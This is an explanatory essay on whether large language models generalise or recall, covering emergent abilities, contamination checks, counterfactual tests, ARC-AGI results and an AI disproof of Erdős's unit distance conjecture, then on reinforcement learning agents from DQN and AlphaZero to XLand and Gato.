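GPT-3's arithmetic improved abruptly as the model grew. The 13-billion-parameter version was poor at most sums, while the 175-billion-parameter version could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers and usually handle three-digit ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

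On a typical graph, performance stays near chance as models get larger, then rises sharply. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance on MMLU, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. On Word in Context, models did no better than chance until PaLM reached 540 billion parameters. Some techniques also helped only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematical problem helped only from about 100 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at following new instructions.

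If this is right, tests on small models say little about what larger ones will do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, with no comparable jump.

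They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump appeared when they counted only perfect answers, but the improvement was smooth when they counted how many digits in the same answers needed correcting. They also generated more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred-question test. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

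Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models even while accuracy stayed flat. But they thought harsh scoring could not be the whole explanation, since jumps also occurred in multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice also has a threshold. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, the jumps disappeared. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that counted only the model's top choice.

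This explains many of the published graphs, but other scientists told Quanta Magazine that it does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes jumps that remain under smoother scoring. In some cases, among models that differ only in their random starting weights, some have the skill and others do not, so the average changes gradually even though individual models differ abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes that appear simultaneously on several continuous measures. Induction heads are another counterexample to the view that every jump is an artefact, because the loss itself jumped. However, that jump happened during the training of a single model, while Wei and Schaeffer disagree about differences between models of different sizes.

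*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises another proposal, which is to plot abilities against pre-training loss instead of model size. On this view, an ability appears once the loss falls below a certain level, regardless of how the developer reached that level. That would fit the Chinchilla result, in which a smaller model with more training outperformed a larger one.

A smooth curve helps with forecasting only if researchers know to look for it. Someone who wants correct sums will count only those, and by that measure a model that gets half the digits right is nearly useless. A researcher who measured the probability a model gave each correct digit could have seen progress much earlier. But as Wei and colleagues point out, researchers still could not predict from the falling loss how large a model had to be before it answered correctly.

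## Telling generalisation from recall

GPT-3's scores on quizzes and exams may reflect recall rather than generalisation. Its training text covered so much of the web that few of the tasks people gave it can have been new, and some of the test questions may have appeared there word for word. Such a model could look general while being competent only on its training data, because that data included nearly everything. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that fills in lost detail with plausible guesses. If he is right, pre-training will help an agent in familiar surroundings but not in new ones, where narrow agents need the help.

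### Three ways to reach the same answer

Suppose a model correctly answers 85 when asked for 47 + 38. It may have memorised the answer from its training text. It may have interpolated between stored examples, guessing 85 because 46 + 38 is 84 and 48 + 38 is 86. Or it may have learned to add, and so generalised to sums that were not in its training text.

A correct answer to a sum doesn't show whether a model memorised the answer, interpolated from similar examples or can add. To find out, a tester has to try sums less like those in the training data. A model that memorised its answers will fail on any sum that wasn't in the text, and one that interpolates will get gradually worse as similar examples become rarer. A model that can add should do about equally well with common and rare numbers. But addition is still a familiar task, so testing generalisation to a new task requires a rule that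 isn't in the training text, which the prompt explains or the model has to discover.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, express the distinction in bits. They divide what a model contains into unintended memorisation, which is information about a specific dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data. To measure storage alone, they trained models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and found that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure also applies to much larger models than theirs, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits. That is about 0.18 bits for each of the 1.4 trillion tokens in its training text, and even a very good compressor needs at least 2 bits per token. So Chinchilla can't have stored most of its training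 text, though it could have stored passages that occur many times, possibly including popular test questions.

Memorising some things doesn't stop a network from generalising about others. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes an experiment in which image classifiers learned random labels for a large set of photographs. The classifiers could clearly memorise, yet the same kinds of network generalised well when the labels were right. Memorising can even help, because a network that stores the penguin as an exception doesn't have to distort what it has learned about other birds.

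### Searching the training text for the test

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the training data. Radford and colleagues did this for GPT-2 by searching WebText for every run of eight tokens in the test sets. For common language-modelling datasets, 3.2% of these runs appeared in WebText on average, less than the 5.9% that appeared in the datasets' own training portions.

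The overlap had a small effect on scores. About 15% of the news documents in CoQA, a test built on conversations about a passage, were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Across all of CoQA, overlap accounted for between 0.5 and 1 of GPT-2's 55 points. The questions and answers themselves can't have been in WebText, because CoQA came out after OpenAI had collected the links for it. On LAMBADA, leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

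Brown and colleagues meant to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they compared scores on all questions with scores on the questions that had no long overlap with the training data. Most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, their overlap check flagged 29% of the questions, and the score on the rest was 3 points lower than the overall score. A much smaller model, with less room to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier.

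The arithmetic check in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is more convincing. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them. For 2,000 subtractions, they found 2. GPT-3 also sometimes failed to carry a one, a mistake that comes from attempting the calculation rather than looking up the answer.

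These searches find copies. They miss a question that someone has paraphrased or translated, and they can't detect interpolation at all.

### Common numbers and rare ones

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested a language model for interpolation. They used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, because its training text is public and they could count how often each number occurs in it. They gave it simple additions, multiplications and unit conversions, such as hours into minutes. A model that had learned to multiply should multiply by 23 about as accurately as by 24. But GPT-J did better on numbers that were common in its training text, and on some tasks its accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

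An interpolator would show this pattern, and it is good evidence that GPT-J's arithmetic was largely interpolation. It is weaker evidence about models in general. A network that is still learning to multiply would also show a gap, because it gets more training on numbers that appear more often. The gap also has to close as models improve, because a model that gets every product right can't do worse on the rare ones.

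### Altered rules and altered numbers

Another approach is to test the same skill under a changed rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. One was two-digit addition in base 9, where the digit 9 doesn't exist and 27 + 62 equals 100. Others used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They also checked whether a model had understood the change, for example by asking it to count past a number ending in 8 in base 9.

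GPT-4 was almost perfect at addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and write about, than in bases 9 and 11. So the frequency of the whole procedure also mattered. But GPT-4's success rate in the rare bases was still far above chance, so its skill at addition had partly carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models have some general ability mixed with a good deal of habit.

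People also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, though most could work out the answers with time and paper. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made a related point in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. GPT-4 had done badly on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. When the researchers let it write and run code to keep track of letter positions, it did about as well as people, so its earlier mistakes apparently came from counting rather than from misunderstanding the analogy.

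Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on average on these versions than on the original questions, and each model's score varied from version to version. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching.

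Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that much of this variation is what chance would produce. If a model has probability p of solving each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is 4 percentage points when p is 0.8. A perfectly consistent model would therefore score anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The original score is also a single draw from this range. For most of the models, the drop was too small to tell apart from chance, and GPT-4o stayed at about 95%.

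A second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* is harder to dismiss. The researchers added irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5. Using every number is a habit learned from a familiar kind of text, and it failed when the text changed slightly, though a defender can say that the models had some reason for it because school problems rarely contain useless facts.

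Failures of this kind may stay local. According to the essay on memorisation, models given an altered brainteaser often answer the famous version instead. The essay suggests that a network can overfit close to a well-known puzzle and still behave sensibly on problems less like it. An agent builder would want to know how far these failures extend, which no single altered test can show.

### Which documents an answer draws on

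In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) worked back from models' answers to their training text. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had been given more or less weight in training. They scored 5 million pre-training documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Half the questions were factual, and the other half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

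The most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, they contained about 7% of the answers for the smaller model and none for the larger. The mathematical answers drew on documents that showed how to do the calculation, often as a formula or code. A document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers, whereas each fact had its own set of documents.

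The same model can therefore recall a country's capital and work out a slope, so it would be wrong to say that it only recalls or only generalises. Influence functions are approximations, and the 5 million documents are a small part of the training data, so an answer to a slope question might be in the rest. But the answers to the factual questions could have been missed in the same way, and those did turn up. The documents also contained the procedures for solving the problems, so the result shows models applying known methods to new numbers, which is generalisation to new examples of a familiar task.

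### Models that stop in the past

All these tests rely on guesses about what was in the training data. A model trained only on old text avoids the problem, because whatever people invented afterwards must be new to it. Such models are called vintage language models, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented one with 13 billion parameters. (Radford is the first author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers.) The model was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. Its makers also released a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation, so that researchers can measure what the later text adds.

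Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as saying that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models on text from before and after their cutoffs. Talkie went from 1.138 bits per byte on the older text to 1.605 on the newer, an increase of 41%. The paper's own model, with a cutoff of 1913, went from 1.235 to 1.604, an increase of 30%. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and a cutoff of 2023, went up by 42%.

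The models need more bits per byte to predict the newer text, so part of what they know is tied to their period. But most of their skill at prediction carries over, since they still need fewer bits than a program like gzip, which typically uses about 3 per byte. A small increase isn't always a good sign, because the smallest in the comparison, 19%, belonged to a model that was already poor at predicting text from its own period. Predicting later prose is also an easier test than it sounds, because English grammar has changed little since 1913. It would be much more impressive if a vintage model could learn a programming language from a few examples in its prompt, or work out a later invention from the science of its day.

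### Puzzles made to be new

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that recall would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule behind the transformation and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, the rules involve only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles private.

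For years, scores on the ARC test were the sceptics' best evidence. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version and GPT-4o about 5%, although GPT-4o could pass professional exams. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 75.7%. The organisers released a harder second version in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 24% that year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the December 2026 results and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

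The third version, from March 2026, is closer to the problem of narrow agents. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid without stating the rules or goal. The score compares the agent's action count with that of first-time human players. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best official score as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol led. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Faisal writes, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved.

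The low scores of early 2026 were partly due to the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its weights unchanged, scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues also left the weights unchanged. They had models write each game's rules as a program and check it against what happened in the game, and reached 99%, though on the public games, which are easier to prepare for.

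A Mnih-style Atari network needed millions of frames to learn one game, whereas these systems learn an unfamiliar game while playing it, from observations in their context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files as it plays. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, and it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

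This is only partial evidence that pre-training on text transfers to new tasks, because developers can train on puzzles of the same general type, and success on new ones is then only local generalisation in Chollet's sense. Language isn't always necessary either. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which trains a small network from scratch on a single puzzle by compressing it, and solves roughly 20% to 34% of the first version. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the second. As late as March 2026, base models that answered without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the first version, so pre-training wasn't enough by itself.

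### A disproof nobody had written

Research mathematics offers the hardest test, because if nobody has solved a problem, no training text contains the solution. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He arranged the points in a suitably scaled square grid, which gives

$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Most experts believed him.

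In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added tools for searching through proofs.

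The model could not have recalled a known proof here. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians discuss how far it went beyond what was known. Points in Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. A natural next step is to replace these with a richer number system. Sawin explains that choosing one such system and taking more and more points from it gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks, so a mathematician who tried this obvious approach would see no reason to go on. The model instead fixed the size of the region from which it took points and let the number system become ever more complex. Number theorists had known for decades that suitable systems exist. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using simpler families of number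 systems, but had found the more complex ones too daunting to pursue.

Timothy Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thinks the list for this proof is fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try number systems of increasing complexity. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who wrote the remarks could have found the counterexample themselves in about the time they spent studying the model's, if anyone had given them a reason to look. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar goes further and credits the model with an original and ingenious idea.

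So the combination was new, although its parts were in the literature. A critic may call that recombination, but it is very different from interpolating between 84 and 86, and much human mathematics works the same way. Xie and colleagues had suggested that models might handle some new tasks through recombination. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro running as a team of agents without internet access, arrived at the same central construction after 15 rounds of exploration.

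Wood warns that a success like this hides all the times an AI has offered a wrong proof. Those failures matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on these systems, but a single correct and unprecedented proof is enough to refute the claim that they only recall.

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, but a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He also expected harder results to follow soon. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, which Faisal credits to Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

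None of these results isolates the effect of pre-training, because the systems also went through reinforcement learning and used a great deal of computation on each problem. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, but it would have to give the base model the same problem to find out what pre-training contributed.

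## Reinforcement learning as the route to generality, and why its agents stayed narrow

For most of the 2010s, reinforcement learning looked like a better route to general AI than predicting text. Agents trained by reward acted from the start, while language models had no goals and only continued sentences. Advocates of reinforcement learning also had a reason to expect broad abilities, which was that an agent can't collect much reward in a complicated world without being good at many things. The argument for pre-training is very similar. Sutskever says that a network can't predict the last page of a detective novel well without following the plot.

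### A single goal that demands many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) stated the argument most fully in *Reward is enough*. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, and his co-author Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They imagine an agent that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. It can collect a few by recognising pebbles and picking them up, but to collect a great many it may need to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent tools, and eventually build a company that quarries and shapes stone. The need for these abilities comes from the environment, since the reward is only for collecting pebbles.

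The argument has four premises:

1. A single number, added up over time, can express a goal.
2. In a rich enough environment, a high total requires perception, memory, planning, language and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence.
3. An agent that comes close to the highest possible total in such an environment therefore has those abilities.
4. Agents can come close to that total in practice by trial and error.

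Critics have disputed the first premise. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that intelligent creatures must balance conflicting objectives, so an agent needs several separate rewards. *Reward is not enough* (2022) cites a proof that for some desirable tasks no reward function of the standard kind exists. Silver and colleagues reply that one number can combine several objectives with different weights. Neither objection does much to weaken the case for breadth, which requires only that some goals expressible as a number are demanding enough to require broad abilities.

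The second premise depends on the environment. Legg and Hutter measured generality by adding up an agent's results over many environments, whereas Silver and colleagues think one environment is enough if it keeps changing. An animal that eats fruit comes across a new tree every day, and it may be injured or live through a drought. To keep eating, it has to apply old lessons to new situations, so generalisation is part of earning reward over a long life.

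Silver and colleagues make a similar case for language. An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can give instructions gets help. They acknowledge that predicting text had brought progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue, but doubt that it is enough. People use language to change what others do, and they sometimes need to say things that no existing text contains, such as how to control a new disease.

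Their main objection to pre-training as a complete route is that unsupervised learning can help an agent understand what it observes but gives no principle for choosing actions. Recorded data are also limited. For example, even a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can try things out can find behaviour better than anything in the recordings.

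TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes Silver and colleagues for repeating their thesis without specific evidence. The criticism is fair for the first three premises, which describe an ideal agent, much as Sutskever's theory describes an ideal compressor. The third premise follows from the second almost by definition, but the fourth is about what real training can achieve. Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, though by 2021 there was nearly a decade of evidence on that question.

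### One algorithm, many networks

The Atari system by Mnih and colleagues is called DQN, short for deep Q-network. For every situation s and action a, its network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. After each move, training pushes the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is a discount factor, set at 0.99, that makes distant rewards count for less. The second term is the network's own estimate of what the best next action is worth. This allows the agent to learn from a good position before the points arrive, and knowledge about a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To discover alternatives, it sometimes acts at random, always at the start of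 training and one time in ten later on.

In 2015 the team extended the experiment to 49 games, and DQN reached at least 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them. The team again used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained a separate network from scratch on each, so each of the 49 networks had learned only one game.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used one method to master Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It was given the rules, began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. Its only reward came at the end of a game, plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Silver and colleagues point out that it discovered new openings in Go and learned about king safety and piece mobility in chess. This supports the idea that a simple reward can produce a variety of skills. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and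 the one for Go couldn't have made a legal move in chess.

OpenAI, founded in late 2015, set out to widen the range of environments. In April 2016 it released Gym, a library that gave hundreds of small tasks and games a common interface, so that researchers could test one algorithm on all of them. Universe, released that December, let an agent use ordinary programs as a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It included more than a thousand environments, among them Atari games, browser games and web tasks. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent general enough to use its experience of some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

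The web tasks came from *World of Bits*, for which Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built about a hundred miniature web pages on which an agent had to click the right button, fill in a form or find a message. They also tried versions of real sites, such as a page for booking flights. An agent that clicks at random almost never completes a booking, so they first trained their networks to imitate people who had done the tasks, then continued with reinforcement learning. The agents still did far worse than people. Andrej Karpathy later judged that the work had come too early.

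OpenAI then put much of its effort into one difficult game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players fight over a map for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota against copies of itself over ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to none. Dota requires teamwork and long-term plans under uncertainty, so the win strongly supported the view that a demanding environment produces sophisticated behaviour. The system's breadth was much less impressive. It played with only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters and received its information as numbers from the game's software instead of looking at the screen. OpenAI used the same learning algorithm to train a robot hand to turn a block, but nothing the Dota network had learned helped the hand.

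### Small changes and new levels

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) tested whether these agents could cope with a slightly different version of a game they knew. The game was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They trained A3C, a faster successor to DQN, on the normal game and then tested it on altered versions without further training. A3C's average score was 0.6 when they moved the paddle up by a few pixels and 9.6 when they put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen.

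These versions weren't much harder. A different kind of system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, scored about 41 with the raised paddle and 35 with the wall. Kansky and colleagues gave it an advantage by supplying a list of the objects on the screen, whereas A3C received only pixels. But A3C did little better when given the same list, scoring 11 and 8. A person who can play Breakout would hardly notice that the paddle had moved. A3C had apparently learned which movements go with which pictures, without separately learning that a ball bounces off a paddle.

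*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) measured the problem more systematically. Researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the same game they had trained on, so a high Atari score didn't show even the weakest form of generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game where the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set and test them on new ones.

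Agents that trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those levels but only about two-thirds of the new ones. The gap narrowed with more training levels, but it was substantial up to about 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. A larger network also helped, as did methods that reduce memorising in image classifiers, such as dropout and training on slightly altered copies of the input.

CoinRun shows that an agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to be narrow. As in the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, enough variety in training made the network rely less on memorising. But sixteen thousand levels were barely enough for one simple game, in which the controls, the obstacles and the goal never changed.

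John Carmack, who co-created Doom and Quake and now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, described two further weaknesses in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025). His team built a robot that plays Atari games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a real joystick, so its actions take effect after a short delay. Classic algorithms got gradually worse as the delay grew, but many of the newest ones, which need less practice, failed. Their internal predictions depended on the game responding to an action at once, as a board game does. People cope well with a reaction delay of more than 160 milliseconds.

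The second weakness is forgetting. An agent that masters one game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first will initially play almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, but Carmack still considers the forgetting unacceptable, since people keep much of a skill for years without practice. Every update to a network changes its output at least slightly for every possible input, and billions of small changes can destroy an old skill. Pre-training avoids much of this because each training step mixes passages from across the data. Carmack thinks this mixing is essential, and that a language model trained on one book after another would forget each book as it learned the next. An agent learning from a single stream of experience, as Silver and colleagues imagine, has no such mixture unless it stores its past experience and replays it.

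### Why reward teaches slowly

A reward carries little information, and it often comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point that arrives 200 moves later is worth only 0.13 points now, and the agent has to work out which of the 200 moves earned it. Carmack's notes give 200 million frames as the standard amount of practice in Atari research. That is more than a month of continuous play, whereas a graduate student can reach a similar level in about an hour.

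An agent has to find a reward before it can learn from one. An Atari joystick and its button allow 18 combinations. If the first reward in a game required one particular sequence of ten of them, an agent acting at random would need about 18¹⁰, or 3.6 trillion, attempts on average. At 15 actions a second, that would take about 75,000 years. Real games are easier because many sequences work, but in Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull before reaching a key, and DQN scored zero. People do better because they already know what ladders and keys are for, which gives them a useful prior.

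Random actions also do harm. In Qbert the player is often at the edge of a pyramid, and one wrong push of the joystick loses a life. Carmack found that agents that choose their best action 90% of the time score much worse than those that do so 99% of the time. An agent that explores more learns about more of the game but may not survive to reach the later parts.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how little an agent learns from each trial. If an agent wins with probability p, the result of a game carries on average

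$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the chances are even, and it can't be more. If the agent wins one game in a thousand, it is only 0.011 bits, so an agent learns least from the results when it plays worst. Playing against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five did, keeps the chances near even and the games informative.

In text prediction, by contrast, a network that has learned nothing gives each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability, so its surprisal at the next token is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A page of 500 tokens then yields about 7,800 bits, the same amount as the results of 7,800 evenly matched games, each of which might take hundreds of moves.

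The comparison measures how much there is to learn from but not how valuable it is, so it overstates the advantage of prediction. Part of surprisal is pure chance rather than useful knowledge, and surprisal drops to a few bits per token as training goes on. Most of the bits are also about things that don't matter for any particular goal, whereas a win or a loss bears directly on what the agent should do, so one bit about an outcome can be worth more than many bits of text.

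Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, used a cake to make the same comparison in a lecture in December 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He didn't say that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. His slide estimated that it provides a few bits of information for some samples, while human labels provide roughly 10 to 10,000 bits per sample and prediction provides millions. The last figure is so high because LeCun was thinking mainly of video, where every frame contains a huge number of pixels to predict. The argument also works for text, though with smaller numbers.

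Silver and colleagues have a reply to this. They say that an effective agent can learn from much more than the reward. It can use its own later estimates, as DQN does, predict what it will observe next, or watch other agents. AlphaZero is a good illustration. It played about 44 million games while learning chess, and if the results had been its only teacher, it would have received at most about as many bits as an untrained predictor's surprisal on 3 million tokens, or some twenty novels. (This ignores draws, which raise the limit somewhat.) But training in fact minimised

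$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the result of the game, z, with the network's forecast, v. The second concerns the choice of move. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through hundreds of possible continuations, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The network learned to give similar probabilities, p, without searching. This term has the same form as the loss of a language model, with moves in place of tokens and the search in place of a human writer.

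AlphaZero could learn a lot from every position because it knew the rules of chess exactly and could try out any move without consequences. Nobody can write down the rules for booking a flight on an unfamiliar website or calming an angry customer. An agent that has to learn such rules from observation again depends on prediction, and people have already recorded an enormous amount of material to predict. In their reply, Silver and colleagues therefore defend reward as an agent's goal but concede that it is a poor signal to learn from.

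Algorithms have also come to need far less experience. On a version of the Atari test that allows only about two hours of practice, systems such as BBF and EfficientZero do roughly as well as people on a typical game. This answers much of the complaint about slow learning, but the agents remain just as narrow because they still learn each game from scratch. Carmack writes that even a state-of-the-art agent "plays like an idiot" when it starts a new game, and that weeks spent mastering dozens of others ought to help.

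### Broader agents from more varied worlds

DeepMind produced the best evidence that reward alone can lead to broad ability. Its 2021 paper *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space in which a program generates each game's landscape and goal. An agent receives its goal as part of its input, and might have to hold a purple cube, stay near a yellow ball or keep out of an opponent's sight. The last generation of agents trained on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes.

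The researchers then tested the agents on games they had kept out of training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Without further training, the agents scored something on all but a handful of the test tasks. When they had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until the goal was met, a general strategy that works in many games and that they had learned from reward, without training on text.

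*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) went further with an agent called AdA. Its tasks had hidden rules, such as which two objects would combine to make a third, and the agent had to discover them by experiment. It had several attempts at each task and a transformer that stored what had happened so far. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, but it improved from one attempt to the next and adapted within a few minutes, about as fast as people did. Reinforcement learning had given AdA in-context learning, which GPT-3 had acquired by predicting text. Generalisation improved when the researchers enlarged the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion.

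These experiments showed that reinforcement learning does not have to produce narrow agents. The Atari networks were narrow largely because each was trained on one game. But XLand's tasks all took place in the same kind of space, with the same physics and a fixed list of objects and relations, so AdA could solve an unfamiliar puzzle there but could not have used a web form. Engineers also had to build the program that generated the tasks. To train an agent this way to book flights, repair programs and settle disputes, they would need a simulator that includes airlines, compilers and people. A language model instead gets its variety from documents that people wrote for other reasons.

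DeepMind tried combining existing tasks in Gato (2022), a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters. A single network played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Its training covered 604 control tasks as well as text and images. Gato learned by imitation, not from reward. The researchers converted recordings of expert agents into sequences of tokens and trained the network to predict the experts' next actions. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the control tasks.

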